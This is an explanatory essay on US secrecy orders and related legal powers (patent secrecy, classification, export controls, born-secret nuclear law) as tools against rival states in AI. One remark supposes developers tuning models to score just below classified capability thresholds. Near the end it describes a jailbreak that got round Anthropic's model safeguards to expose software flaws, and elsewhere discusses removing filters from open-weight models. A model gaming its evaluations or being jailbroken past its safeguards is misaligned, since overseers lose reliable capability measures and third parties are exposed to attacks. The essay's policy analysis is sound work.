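# Government secrecy orders on AI research as a means of holding back rival states

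## What a secrecy order is and what it would have to achieve

A secrecy order is a government command not to disclose an invention or a finding. In American law, the term refers more narrowly to an order that the Commissioner for Patents places on a patent application under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 (now 35 U.S.C. §§ 181–188). While the order is in force, the applicant cannot receive a patent or tell outsiders about the invention. Congress had given the Patent Office a similar power in wartime, and the 1951 Act extended it to peacetime.

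Some people propose that governments issue secrecy orders to artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, in the hope that rival states would learn less about AI projects and get less military use out of AI. American officials have run the patent secrecy procedure for more than seventy years, and their experience shows what such an order involves and the limits of its power.

A secrecy order is an exception within patent law, which otherwise exists to make inventions public. An inventor publishes the invention in return for a temporary monopoly on it. Anyone can read the published patent, including foreign intelligence services. *Every Patent Is a Spy Report* (Keller, 2026) calls patent filings the world's largest open-source intelligence database.

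### One application under the Act

Suppose a small company in Ohio with no government contract finds a way to train image-recognition software with a tenth of the usual computing power. It applies for a patent and mentions picking out vehicles in radar images as one of several uses.

Staff at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) screen every application on arrival, under the rules in the USPTO's *Manual of Patent Examining Procedure* (2023). IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) describes a court motion that said 25 of the office's nearly 9,000 examiners do this screening and spend little more than two minutes on each application. The unions behind the motion wanted to show that national security is a minor part of the office's work, so they had a reason to play down the screening. A former commissioner of patents also put the number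 of screeners at a few dozen, in a declaration for the same case.

If the screener finds that publication *might* harm national security, the patent office opens the application to the defence agencies. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* gives access to the Secretary of Defense, the Atomic Energy Commission (whose role the Department of Energy now has) and any other agency the President designates. Everyone who reads the application signs a dated acknowledgement, which goes into the file. Meanwhile, the office withholds publication for at least six months from filing or three months from the referral, whichever ends later.

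The agency must then meet a stricter test and conclude that disclosure *would* harm national security. Once it tells the Commissioner so, the Commissioner must issue the order. In the words of a U.S. Congress report, the patent office "waits table for invention secrecy". It issues orders when an agency asks and lifts them when the agency agrees. Otherwise, it can do little more than try to talk the agency out of a request by pointing out that the invention has already appeared in print.

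The Ohio company could receive one of two kinds of order. USPTO's *Secrecy Orders* describes a Type I order, which is in effect a restriction on exports and leaves the company fairly free to use its invention at home. A Type III order is much harsher: the company may tell nobody without the Commissioner's written consent, though the office often attaches a permit that loosens the ban. (Type II is for firms that already have a security agreement with the Department of Defense. It puts the application under the rules for classified information, meaning information that the government has marked as secret and shows only to people it has cleared.)

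Either way, the order covers the invention as well as the paperwork. It restricts disclosure "in any form", so the company's engineers cannot present the method in a conference talk. It also extends to any other patent application that contains a significant part of the same matter. Under the general rule, the company may not describe the method even to its own employees if they did not already know about it. It must warn any American in the United States to whom it has already described the method. If it has described the method to a foreign national, or to anyone abroad, it must not mention the order to that person, but must send the USPTO the person's name and address and an account of what it disclosed.

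Examiners with security clearances continue to examine the application in a secure location, according to USPTO's *Examination of Secrecy Order Cases*, but the office stops just short of granting a patent. Filing abroad is also mostly barred. Under the U.S. Code, anyone who makes an invention in the United States needs a licence from the office to file for a foreign patent within six months of the American filing. If the invention is under a secrecy order, the office can grant that licence only with the agency's consent. A Type I order does allow filing in listed countries that have reciprocal security agreements with the United States. The list currently has 18 countries, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom but not China or Russia.

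An order lasts one year. The agency can have it renewed each year by stating that the national interest still requires it, and the statute does not limit the number of renewals. Most orders do continue from year to year, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group that has long collected figures on them. During a war or a declared national emergency, orders remain in force without renewal until some months after the war or emergency ends.

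The company can challenge the order by petitioning the Commissioner to lift it, for instance on the ground that earlier publications make it futile. If the Commissioner refuses, the company has sixty days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) explains that the office passes these petitions to the defence agency that asked for secrecy, which then decides them. The office expects about five petitions a year to lift an order and about twenty for permission to disclose something or change the terms. Hansen, a patent attorney with more than 25 years' practice, says in the video *Your patent sucks* (2026) that an applicant cannot ask a court to lift the order.

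A court can award money. The company's right to compensation begins when the patent office tells it that, apart from the order, its application is fit for a patent. The agency may then settle, or it may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair and leave the company to sue for the rest. Hansen points out that an inventor whose product never reached the market has little evidence of what it would have earned. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* records that Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic brought a claim against the Air Force in 2014 and settled the following year for $63,000.

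Anyone who knows of the order and wilfully discloses the invention commits a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The patent office may also treat the application as abandoned, in which case the company forfeits its claims against the government. The prison term is a serious threat to a start-up. A large AI company could easily pay the fine, though losing a patent might matter to it.

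### How many orders there are, and on whose work

At the end of September 2024, the close of the US fiscal year, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force. The yearly counts below are USPTO figures published in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*.

| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New orders | Orders lifted | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
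| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

Hansen reports 6,543 orders in force and 18 new orders on private inventors for fiscal year 2025, but names no source for either number. The unions said in their court motion that there were about 50 new orders a year. That figure fits 2020 and 2021 but is far below the official count for 2024.

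Even the 2024 figure amounts to fewer than one order per thousand new patent applications. Squires (2026), the patent office's director, reported about 475,233 applications for fiscal year 2025, 2% more than the year before.

The last column of the table matters most for AI. In most cases, the government supported the work that led to the invention (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). It often has a property interest in the result, and the law then sets a lower standard, under which the agency concerned need only believe that publication *might* do harm. The inventors are typically defence contractors or government laboratories, which are used to secrecy. The Navy and the Air Force together sponsored 281 of the 356 new orders in 2024.

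A "John Doe" order is a secrecy order on a private inventor whose work the government neither paid for nor owns. The Ohio company would receive one of these. They are unusual because they silence people who never agreed to keep a secret, and the Federation of American Scientists (2007) called them a constitutional anomaly that nobody had yet successfully challenged in court. Over the five years in the table, the office issued 674 new orders, of which 76 were John Doe orders. None of the jump in 2024 came from orders on private inventors. Since private companies now do most of the leading work in AI, a secrecy policy for AI would have to rely on the kind of order that officials use least.

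### What the screeners look for

The screeners work from a list of sensitive subjects supplied by the military services. The current edition is secret, or nearly so, and the Federation of American Scientists (2018) concluded that outsiders therefore cannot know the system's scope. But an old edition, the Armed Services Patent Advisory Board's *Patent Security Category Review List* (1971), is public and includes AI.

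The list's "Computers" heading includes an item for "computer systems with artificial intelligence capability where military use is specified". Only the Army Materiel Command registered an interest in it. The item may have been added after the list was first drawn up, since a guide in the archive of the Federation of American Scientists mentions revisions in 1978, 1979 and 1984, and the released copy contains a note from 1994.

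Because of the condition at the end of the item, it would not cover a general method for training AI if the applicant left out uses such as tanks and radar. Other entries are broader. One covers anything developed under a Defense Department contract. Another covers any new device or method with a possible military use and "extraordinary characteristics" beyond the state of the art, which could describe a good deal of recent AI. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the list also called for review of civilian technology, such as solar cells with an efficiency above 20%. Being on the list leads only to a referral, however, and the agencies still have to ask for an order.

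The next edition made public, the Department of Defense's *Patent Security Category Review List* (2009), reveals much less. Officials released it after a Freedom of Information Act appeal but blacked out everything under the heading "Computers". In 2012 the USPTO asked for public comment on whether it should also withhold patents of great economic importance, but the statute still refers only to national security.

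Outsiders cannot tell whether any of the orders in force covers an AI invention. The patent office publishes counts by sponsor and by type of order, not by technology, and the Federation of American Scientists confirms that the subjects of current orders stay secret. Researchers can look up some inventions after an agency lifts the order, so an AI case could become public years later.

### What the Act cannot reach

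The secrecy order process starts with a patent application. If nobody files one, the screeners have nothing to read and the Commissioner has nothing to put an order on. Much of what matters in AI never passes through the patent office, so these orders cannot cover it.

A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers, the *model weights*. The program turns its input, such as a sentence or an image, into numbers, multiplies and adds them using the weights, layer after layer, and turns the result into an answer. At first the weights are random and the answers are useless. During training, a computer runs the model on vast quantities of examples, measures how wrong each answer is, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models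 at a given time, and training one takes an enormous amount of computing.

Running a finished model takes far less than developing one. Anyone with a copy of the weights, some standard software and enough chips can use it without knowing how the developer made it. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and these models are called *open-weight models*. A secrecy order cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

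A *training method* is knowledge of how to produce good weights. It covers which examples to use and in what order, how to arrange the layers, how to adjust the numbers without the process going wrong, and how to reward the model afterwards for useful answers. A method may be short enough to write on a few pages or for one engineer to remember, whereas weights fill hard disks. The two therefore leak in different ways, and an order that protects one may do nothing to protect the other.

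The screeners see a developer's method only if the developer applies for a patent, as the Ohio company did. The company could instead have kept the method as a trade secret, which is often the better choice in AI. A rival can buy an engine and take it apart, but customers who use an AI model over the internet see only its answers. (Another developer can still use those answers for *distillation*, which means training a new model on them so that it picks up some of the older model's abilities.) The company's researchers could also have published a paper. American patent law lets inventors file up to a year after publication, but a secrecy order would then cover a method that was already public.

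A patent application describes an invention in words and drawings and does not normally contain model weights. It is unclear whether an order on the Ohio company's method would oblige it to keep secret the models it had trained with that method, because the phrase "in any form" is open to interpretation. Under its rules, the USPTO does not show defence agencies applications for inventions made outside the United States, so a method from a laboratory in London would generally escape this review even if its owner sought an American patent.

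The Act would apply to AI developers who sought a patent, but not to those who kept their findings secret or published them without seeking one. Restraining AI research through secrecy would therefore require secrecy orders in the wider sense of government commands not to disclose a finding, whether or not a patent is involved. Such commands would have to rest on other legal powers.

### Know-how and status information

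A command of that wider kind could protect two types of information. The first is *know-how*, which helps a rival build a system. For example, a foreign engineer who read the Ohio company's training method could cut the cost of the next training run. The second is *status information*, which covers how far a project has got and what it is for. Suppose the Air Force has tested the company's software on a reconnaissance aircraft and intends to put it into service within a year. Nobody could build anything from that fact, but a rival government might respond by speeding up its own programme or hiding its vehicles better.

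A patent application consists almost entirely of know-how, and the Act exists mainly to protect that. But some of the procedure also reflects a concern with status information. The USPTO warns that an order does not mean the government has adopted the invention, and does not indicate the invention's value. The rule against telling foreign recipients about an order probably has a similar motive, since they would learn which of the things they had seen was worth a second look.

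An order on know-how works if the rival builds more slowly or at greater cost. An order on status information would have to work by influencing the rival's decisions, and a government that cannot see how far its competitor has got may relax or may assume the worst.

### The five claims

A secrecy order on AI research will hurt a rival state more than it hurts the issuing state only if five claims are all true. Most of them are matters of degree. For example, delaying a rival's access to a method by eighteen months may be worthwhile in a field that moves as fast as AI, even if the rival eventually gets it.

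1. The state can reach the information. This fails if the people who hold it work abroad, or if no official with power over them ever learns that it exists.

2. The order stops its release. This fails if the information is already out, if insiders leak it or spies steal it, or if a court refuses to enforce the order.

3. The rival cannot get it another way. This fails if the rival's own researchers make the same discovery, or if they can work it out from open-weight models, from distillation or from people they hire.

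4. The rival's forces need it. This fails if those forces can do what they want with older or freely available models, or if their real shortage is of something else, such as chips, data or trained officers.

5. The loss at home is smaller than the rival's. This fails if researchers in the state that issues the order, no longer able to read and correct one another's work, slow down by more than the rival does.

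## The reasons given for restricting AI research

People who want governments to restrict AI research have stated at least six different aims, and a secrecy order that serves one may do nothing for another.

| Aim | What must stay hidden | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| Deny know-how to a rival state | Training methods, designs, model weights | The rival's developers |
| Hide status information | How far a project has got and what it is for | The rival's government |
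| Weaken a rival's armed forces | Whatever those forces could put to use | The rival's military |
| Keep dangerous methods from non-state groups | Anything that helps with weapons or hacking | Everyone outside a trusted circle |
| Protect economic advantage | Inventions likely to earn money | Foreign companies |
| Keep a capability for one's own agencies | The capability, and often its existence | Everyone, including the public at home |

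The five claims apply in full only when the target is a rival state. A government that wants to keep a weapons recipe from terrorists, for example, does not have to show that any foreign army lacks it.

Official notices, reports and interviews are good evidence of people's stated aims but weaker evidence of their real ones, because an official with several motives will tend to announce the most respectable one. They also cannot show that secrecy would work.

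### The 2012 proposal on economic security

In April 2012, the USPTO asked for comments on secrecy orders for inventions of great economic value. Its notice in the Federal Register (2012) took the reason for such orders from a report by a House appropriations subcommittee. The office publishes most applications 18 months after filing but needs about three years to process one. In the meantime, foreign companies can read the application, design around the invention and take the market before the American inventor has raised any money. The subcommittee wanted the United States to receive the "first benefits" of its inventors' ideas, which it called economic security.

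The scheme would have copied the national security procedure, except that some government body would pick out applications whose publication could hurt the economy. The USPTO took no position on the idea but put thirteen questions about it to the public, several of which pointed to weaknesses. For example, it asked how American inventors would keep up with the newest technical information if the government hid it from them too, and whether other countries would pass similar laws. Four more questions dealt with the existing national security orders. In one of these, the USPTO asked whether patent lawyers commonly word applications to escape the screeners' notice.

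Steven Aftergood, replying for the Federation of American Scientists (2012), argued that secrecy orders for economically sensitive inventions would have no natural limit. Military technology is fairly well defined, so officials can list the sensitive subjects. But any valid patent might bring economic benefits, so a list of economically sensitive subjects would have to include everything. He also found it odd to help inventors by punishing them for disclosing their own work. Inventors can already ask to delay publication if they don't file abroad, and they probably know better than an official what their inventions are worth.

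An order could have helped foreign competitors. An inventor who wants a foreign patent to count from the American filing date must apply abroad within a year. The patent lawyer Bob Stoll, quoted in Faegre Drinker's *Bob Stoll Quoted in Bloomberg Businessweek on Congressional Order for Secrecy Provisions* (2012), said that inventors whose applications stay secret cannot patent their ideas in other countries. A foreign company that had the same idea could then use it freely at home. According to the notice, the American company might also lose the right to export its product.

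Davis (2012) reported in *IP Groups Tell US Not To Keep Valuable Patents Secret* that two leading intellectual property groups said the plan would stifle innovation and undermine the economy. Groups representing research universities also opposed it (Research Professional News, 2012). All these groups had an interest in patenting and publishing freely, but Aftergood's point about limits is valid regardless of who makes it, and it applies strongly to AI. A cheaper way to train a model is worth money in almost every industry, so an economic test would cover nearly the whole field.

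### What officials are said to have told Marc Andreessen

The best-known claim that American officials have considered classifying AI research comes from Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI start-ups. He made the claim to the journalist Bari Weiss in December 2024 on *Honestly*, a Free Press podcast. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) reports that he came away "very scared" after meeting Biden administration officials that May.

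By his account, he told the officials they could not restrict mathematics that was already public. They answered that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and would do the same to the mathematics used in AI if it decided it needed to.

Andreessen has not said publicly which official made the remark. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes his business partner, Ben Horowitz, as saying on a podcast that they had met White House officials including Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser. That does not show that either man made the remark. TechCrunch reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, disputed Andreessen's description of the meetings. No official who was present seems to have confirmed or denied the remark in public. The story was still circulating in February 2026, when AWG (2026)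 asked Horowitz about it in *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz*.

Andreessen had an incentive to make the meetings sound alarming, because he had endorsed Donald Trump for president and gave them as a main reason. Even if he remembers the remark exactly, the officials described something they could do under certain conditions and did not say why they would do it. The rest of his story is about control of an industry. In an earlier version, told to the podcaster Joe Rogan and transcribed in Grabien's *Marc Andreessen on How the Biden Administration Wanted To Control AI*, the officials expected a few large companies under complete government control and told him that AI start-ups were not worth founding. Classification could help bring that about, but it could equally be used to hold back China.

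The officials' reply did not answer his objection either, because classifying a field would not take back the textbooks and papers that people around the world already own.

### Denying know-how to China

Those who argue for secrecy against China usually begin with the risk of theft. Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, an American consultancy on AI and national security. Their *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) considers how the United States could build and protect *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people at every task.

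The Harrises argue that a discovery in California may reach the Chinese military before it reaches the American one. Chinese intelligence services can break into an American AI company, while American agencies may not lawfully spy on one and are told little by the companies. The Harrises conclude that the United States has no lead until it secures its laboratories. They think it quite possible that China would wait until an American company came close to superintelligence, copy what it needed, quietly sabotage the company's further work and complete the development itself.

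Some advocates of restricting AI research propose to delay China's progress, protect American research from theft, and speed up that research only once it is secure. They argue that faster progress in a laboratory with poor security would help China at least as much as the United States. They want a long lead partly for military reasons and partly to gain time, since nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligent system.

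The Harrises interviewed more than 100 people, including researchers at leading AI companies and former special forces soldiers. One researcher said it was a running joke that his laboratory was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because of all the spying. They also cite public cases, such as a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets for Chinese firms. This is decent evidence that China tries to steal AI research and sometimes succeeds. Their stronger claim, that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, is harder to check because most of their sources are anonymous and they blacked out long passages of the report.

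A secrecy order would also do little against the theft the Harrises describe, because it restrains people who might disclose something willingly, not thieves. The Harrises mostly recommend physical and technical protection, such as new data centres far from cities, parts not made in China, and careful vetting of staff. An order could not replace that protection, but it could add to it by stopping a company's own researchers from presenting a guarded method at a conference.

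The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold explicitly calls for secrecy. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025), published on the defence website War on the Rocks, responds to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei had proposed a law requiring AI developers to publish their safety tests and their plans for reducing risk. Arnold welcomes the disclosure but thinks it could do nothing to keep out Chinese spies and saboteurs. He compares AI laboratories to private nuclear facilities, where publishing a safety report would hardly be enough protection.

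Arnold's proposal sorts models by risk:

- Low-risk models would stay unregulated, apart from a little public disclosure.
- Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to publish safety information, while the state enforced secrecy for their most sensitive assets, such as model weights and new algorithms.
- High-risk models, and the methods for building them, would become state secrets. Their developers would need security clearances and data centres that the government audits.

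A task force of laboratory executives, independent scientists and security officials would decide where a model belonged, using criteria such as how well it could plan and act on its own.

Arnold has written at length about the harm that excessive government secrecy does, so he does not favor it by default. He also disagrees with Amodei less than it seems, because his middle tier requires both openness about safety and secrecy about methods. But he takes much of his evidence on weak laboratory security from the Harrises, so his article does little to confirm theirs independently.

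Both works assume that keeping know-how from China would weaken its armed forces. Arnold warns that China could gain military and economic superiority if it reached advanced AI first, and the Harrises expect superintelligence to be effectively a weapon. The assumption is reasonable if they are right about superintelligence. But neither work explains which methods China's armed forces would need to steal for the ordinary systems that armies use today.

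### Keeping dangerous methods from terrorists

Secrecy could also be aimed at groups much weaker than China. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments should protect model weights and research ideas from well-funded terrorist organisations, and from employees who might leak them because they believe everyone should have the technology. (Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI.) The paper rejects the larger goal of keeping such information from a superpower as implausible.

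The main worry is biological weapons. If somebody published the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist, nobody could withdraw them. Hendrycks and his co-authors think publication could be far worse than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to make and release a pathogen. They suggest an international agreement against publishing the weights of such models.

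Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, make a fuller case for classifying research itself. They would require developers to get government approval before releasing a model, and researchers to have the government declassify a finding before publishing it. The declassification rule follows the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts nuclear weapons information even when private individuals produce it. They argue that if chips are comparable to uranium, better algorithms are comparable to nuclear physics.

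The paper gives three reasons for classification. It would keep dangerous methods from malicious groups, slow the arrival of AI systems that nobody can control, and stop a country from handing valuable intellectual property to its rivals. The paper gives far more space to the first two reasons and mentions rivals only briefly. It calls classification sound policy but does not specifically endorse making it a priority, and much of the paper concerns the constitutional challenges that classification would face.

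The nuclear record cited in favour of restriction gives more support to keeping AI from terrorists than to holding back rival states. Nine states have nuclear weapons, while no terrorist group is publicly known to have one. Secrecy therefore did not keep the bomb from determined governments, though it may have helped to keep it from others. Even that is uncertain, because a terrorist group would also need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make. Once an AI model's weights have leaked or been published, a group that can rent or buy enough chips to run the model faces no comparable barrier.

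Secrecy is also more effective against a small group than against a rival state. China has thousands of AI researchers who may make the same discovery within months, whereas a terrorist cell usually has to wait until somebody publishes it.

### Keeping a capability for one's own agencies

Some people suspect governments of a motive they do not state publicly. In this view, the American government tried to delay the spread of strong cryptography so that its own agencies could benefit first, and it may be using secrecy orders, among other tools, to do the same with AI. People raised this suspicion long before today's AI systems existed, more as a question than an accusation. It is hard to test, because an agency with this motive would have good reason to state a different one.

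The Harrises are open about part of their motive. They want a national project to turn new AI capabilities into offensive operations against China as soon as those capabilities appear. Ordinary Americans would get the benefits later, through what the Harrises call an economic "offramp".

Events in 2026 gave more definite grounds for the suspicion. Anthropic's language model Mythos was so good at finding ways to break into computers that the government considered it a security risk. Anthropic wanted to expand access from about 50 firms to 120. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that the White House opposed this on security grounds, and also said it was worried that Anthropic would not have enough computing power left to serve government customers. Anthropic denied any shortage. In April, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says*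 (2026) reported that the White House was moving to give federal agencies access to the model.

The government tried to limit private access to the model while widening its own. Officials may have done this because they wanted to use the model first, or because they feared hackers and wanted to find the security holes in federal computers before anyone else did. Either motive could also explain the curbs on AI code-breaking research later that year.

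### Where the aims conflict

Suppose an AI model discovers a way to break into a common type of internet router, and the government orders its developer to keep quiet. If the aim is to prevent harm, officials should tell the router's manufacturer at once, wait for a repair and then lift the order. If the aim is to spy on foreign networks, they should tell nobody, because a repair would make the discovery useless. The order could read the same in both cases. Whether officials warn the people at risk and end the secrecy once the danger has passed is better evidence of their purpose than the reason they give.

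Whom to exclude also depends on the aim. Both the Harrises and Hendrycks and his co-authors observe that many researchers at American AI companies are Chinese nationals. The Harrises consider this a serious security problem, since the Chinese government can put pressure on people with family in China. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that removing these researchers would drive their talent abroad and harm American AI more than protect it. Anyone worried mainly about terrorism can keep most of them on, but anyone worried mainly about China has to decide whether leaks would do more harm than losing the researchers. Neither work offers figures that would settle this.

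A government that fears terrorists also has reason to cooperate with its rival. Hendrycks and his co-authors want the United States to encourage China to keep track of its AI chips, much as it once helped Russia secure its nuclear material. This would make little sense if the aim were to keep China ignorant of AI research and behind the United States.

The sharpest conflict concerns status information. The Harrises have a reason to hide it, because they expect China to strike when an American company gets close to superintelligence. Yet they admit, and everyone they consulted agreed, that a national project would use so much electricity that China would know about it from the start. They also want the United States to commit publicly to democratic oversight of the project, which would mean disclosing a good deal about its purpose, in the hope that other countries will prefer it to a Chinese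 one.

Hendrycks and his co-authors want rivals to see into each other's data centres. They expect states to hold each other back by threatening to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for domination. Such a threat is safe only if each side can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one. A state that hides everything may provoke an attack on a harmless data centre, and even a rumour of hidden work could do damage.

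They suggest a way to reveal status information without giving away know-how. An AI system would inspect the code and commands inside a data centre and report only whether anyone there was building a forbidden kind of model. A human inspector would be less safe, since people remember what they see and may pass it on. They acknowledge that the idea is speculative. It would also require a government to let its rival check work that a strict secrecy order would forbid anyone to mention.

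## Which legal powers could reach AI research, and what courts allow

The Invention Secrecy Act binds only people who apply for patents. To keep other AI research secret, American officials could classify it, write secrecy into contracts, invoke the law on nuclear secrets or demand export licences. Most of these powers do not cover the most important case for AI, in which a company or university makes a discovery with its own money and wants to publish it.

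### Classification by executive order

Presidents set the rules for ordinary classified information by executive order. The current one, Executive Order 13526 of 2009, lets designated officials mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how badly its release could damage national security. They may classify only information that the government owns, controls or produced, or that someone produced for it. They may not classify basic scientific research unless it clearly relates to national security.

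An official therefore cannot classify the Ohio company's training method simply by declaring it dangerous, because the government has no claim on it. The Air Force can classify the results of its own test of the company's software, and the date it expects to put the software into service, because it produced that information. Classification works well for hiding the status of the government's own projects, but it does little to contain know-how developed in private laboratories.

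A classification marking does not by itself prevent disclosure either. In 1971 the New York Times obtained the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher point out that the marking did not stop the newspaper from printing them, so the government had to ask a court to stop it. Prosecutors can charge a leaker under the Espionage Act, but a public trial may expose further secrets, so agencies often deal with leaks internally. Punishment also comes too late to get the information back. Secret American assessments of the war in Ukraine spread through Discord chat rooms in early 2023, and the man who leaked them, Jack Teixeira, pleaded guilty a year later.

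### Contracts and clearances

The government can bring private researchers under secrecy rules if they agree to it. An agency that funds AI research can require the researchers to get its approval before publishing. A standard Defense Department contract clause requires this approval even for unclassified work, except fundamental research. Anyone who wants to see classified material must obtain a security clearance and sign a lifelong nondisclosure agreement.

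Courts readily enforce such promises. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for the review he had agreed to. The government did not claim in court that the book contained secrets, but in *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take everything he had earned from it.

This power is strong, but it covers only people who sign. A clearance also protects the secrets that the government shares with a company, not the company's own discoveries. The government has more leverage over a company that wants government contracts. Lawfare argues that federal purchasing rules can in effect impose a licensing requirement on AI developers even where the president has disclaimed one. Officials can also ask for silence, as the National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly asked two AI companies to pause their cryptography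 research later in 2026.

### Executive Order 14409

The disclaimer that Lawfare had in mind is in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order tells agencies to develop classified tests of how capable AI models are at hacking and related tasks. The director of the NSA then decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

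Developers can offer the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The government then helps choose those partners, so that organisations such as power companies and banks can strengthen their defences before attackers get similar tools. The scheme is voluntary, and the order explicitly says that it does not authorise compulsory licensing for developing, publishing or releasing AI models.

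The order therefore does not silence researchers, but it keeps the government's side of the review secret. Semafor reports that the White House discussed its framework for the reviews with OpenAI and Anthropic but does not plan to publish the details. AI safety advocates have criticised this. Semafor's columnist concedes that secret tests inspire little confidence, and notes that nobody approves medicines that way. But he thinks there is little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify an AI model as safe. In his view, the main benefit of the reviews is to give the government a head start in attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway.

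Publishing the tests would probably also help rivals by showing them which kinds of attack American officials think AI can already carry out, and by letting a developer adjust a model to score just below the threshold.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies weaknesses in the voluntary approach. Large developers may decline to take part, and a 30-day review may be too short to find the dangers. The reviews could also gather sensitive details of many companies' models in federal computer systems. Those systems would then be an attractive target for spies, including those of the rivals the scheme is meant to keep powerful AI away from.

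### Nuclear secrets inside AI models

The Atomic Energy Act binds private researchers without their consent. It restricts information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, and about producing the material for them, from the moment the information exists. No official has to examine or mark it first. This is the *born-secret* doctrine, and it applies whether the information comes from a government laboratory, a company or a student working alone.

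Anyone who passes on such information commits a crime if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe that the information will be used to do so. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work.

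Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, apply the doctrine to AI. If a model answers a question with instructions for building a bomb, its developer may have communicated restricted information, even if the model pieced the instructions together from public documents. They distinguish between two cases:

- If the developer keeps the weights on its own computers, it can filter the answers. Only an answer that contains a nuclear secret might then be restricted, and the model itself might not be.
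- If the developer publishes the weights, users can remove or avoid the filters. The weights themselves might then count as born secret from the point in training when the model absorbed the information.

On this argument, publishing some open-weight models could already be a crime. The argument is plausible but untested, and it relies heavily on one case, *United States v. Progressive*, which does not bind other courts. The intent requirement could protect many developers, although Zhang and Henderson observe that the judge in that case inferred the magazine's "reason to believe" largely from the danger of the information. A company that has publicly warned about nuclear risks from its models would find it harder to plead ignorance.

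But the doctrine offers little help against China. A general method for training AI is not nuclear weapons information, so the Act does not cover it. China has had hydrogen bombs since 1967, so it would gain little from a chatbot's account of how to build one. The Act is more useful for keeping weapons information from terrorists and states that have no bomb.

The Atomic Energy Act matters to AI mainly as a model for a new law. If Congress made certain AI research born secret, the rule would cover the Ohio company's method as soon as an engineer wrote it down. But in the 1954 Act, Congress also directed officials to encourage the release of scientific information, because free exchange and criticism are essential to progress. The fifth claim, that the loss at home must be smaller than the rival's, reflects the same concern that secrecy slows progress.

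### Export controls

Export controls already apply to a much wider range of technology. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to require a licence for sending goods, software or technical information abroad, regardless of who paid for the work. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of controlled items. It can also send a single company an "is informed" letter saying that a particular export now needs a licence, which takes effect immediately and without public consultation.

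The rule on *deemed exports* treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export. If an engineer in Ohio explains a controlled method to a Chinese colleague, for example, the law counts the conversation as an export to China. The rule covers anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and it would severely affect AI laboratories if their methods were controlled. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* estimates that more than half of the researchers at the top AI companies are foreign nationals. The institute regards these researchers as a security risk, so it has no reason to understate their number, but the rule would be a heavy burden even if the true share were much smaller.

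Export controls cannot easily stop a company from publishing its secrets, because they have two large exemptions. One covers information and software that have already been published. The other covers fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists normally share, as long as they intend to publish and have not accepted restrictions on doing so. The Ohio company could therefore need a licence to explain a controlled method privately to a Chinese engineer, but could generally post the method online without a licence.

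Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that until 2026 the government used export controls in AI almost entirely to restrict chips. A Biden administration rule extended the controls to some model weights in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

### The Anthropic access cut of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter about its two most capable public models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable is a version of Mythos with weaker abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. According to News Times (2026), reprinting a Bloomberg report, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did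 not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it understood that officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It said it had seen a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor software flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

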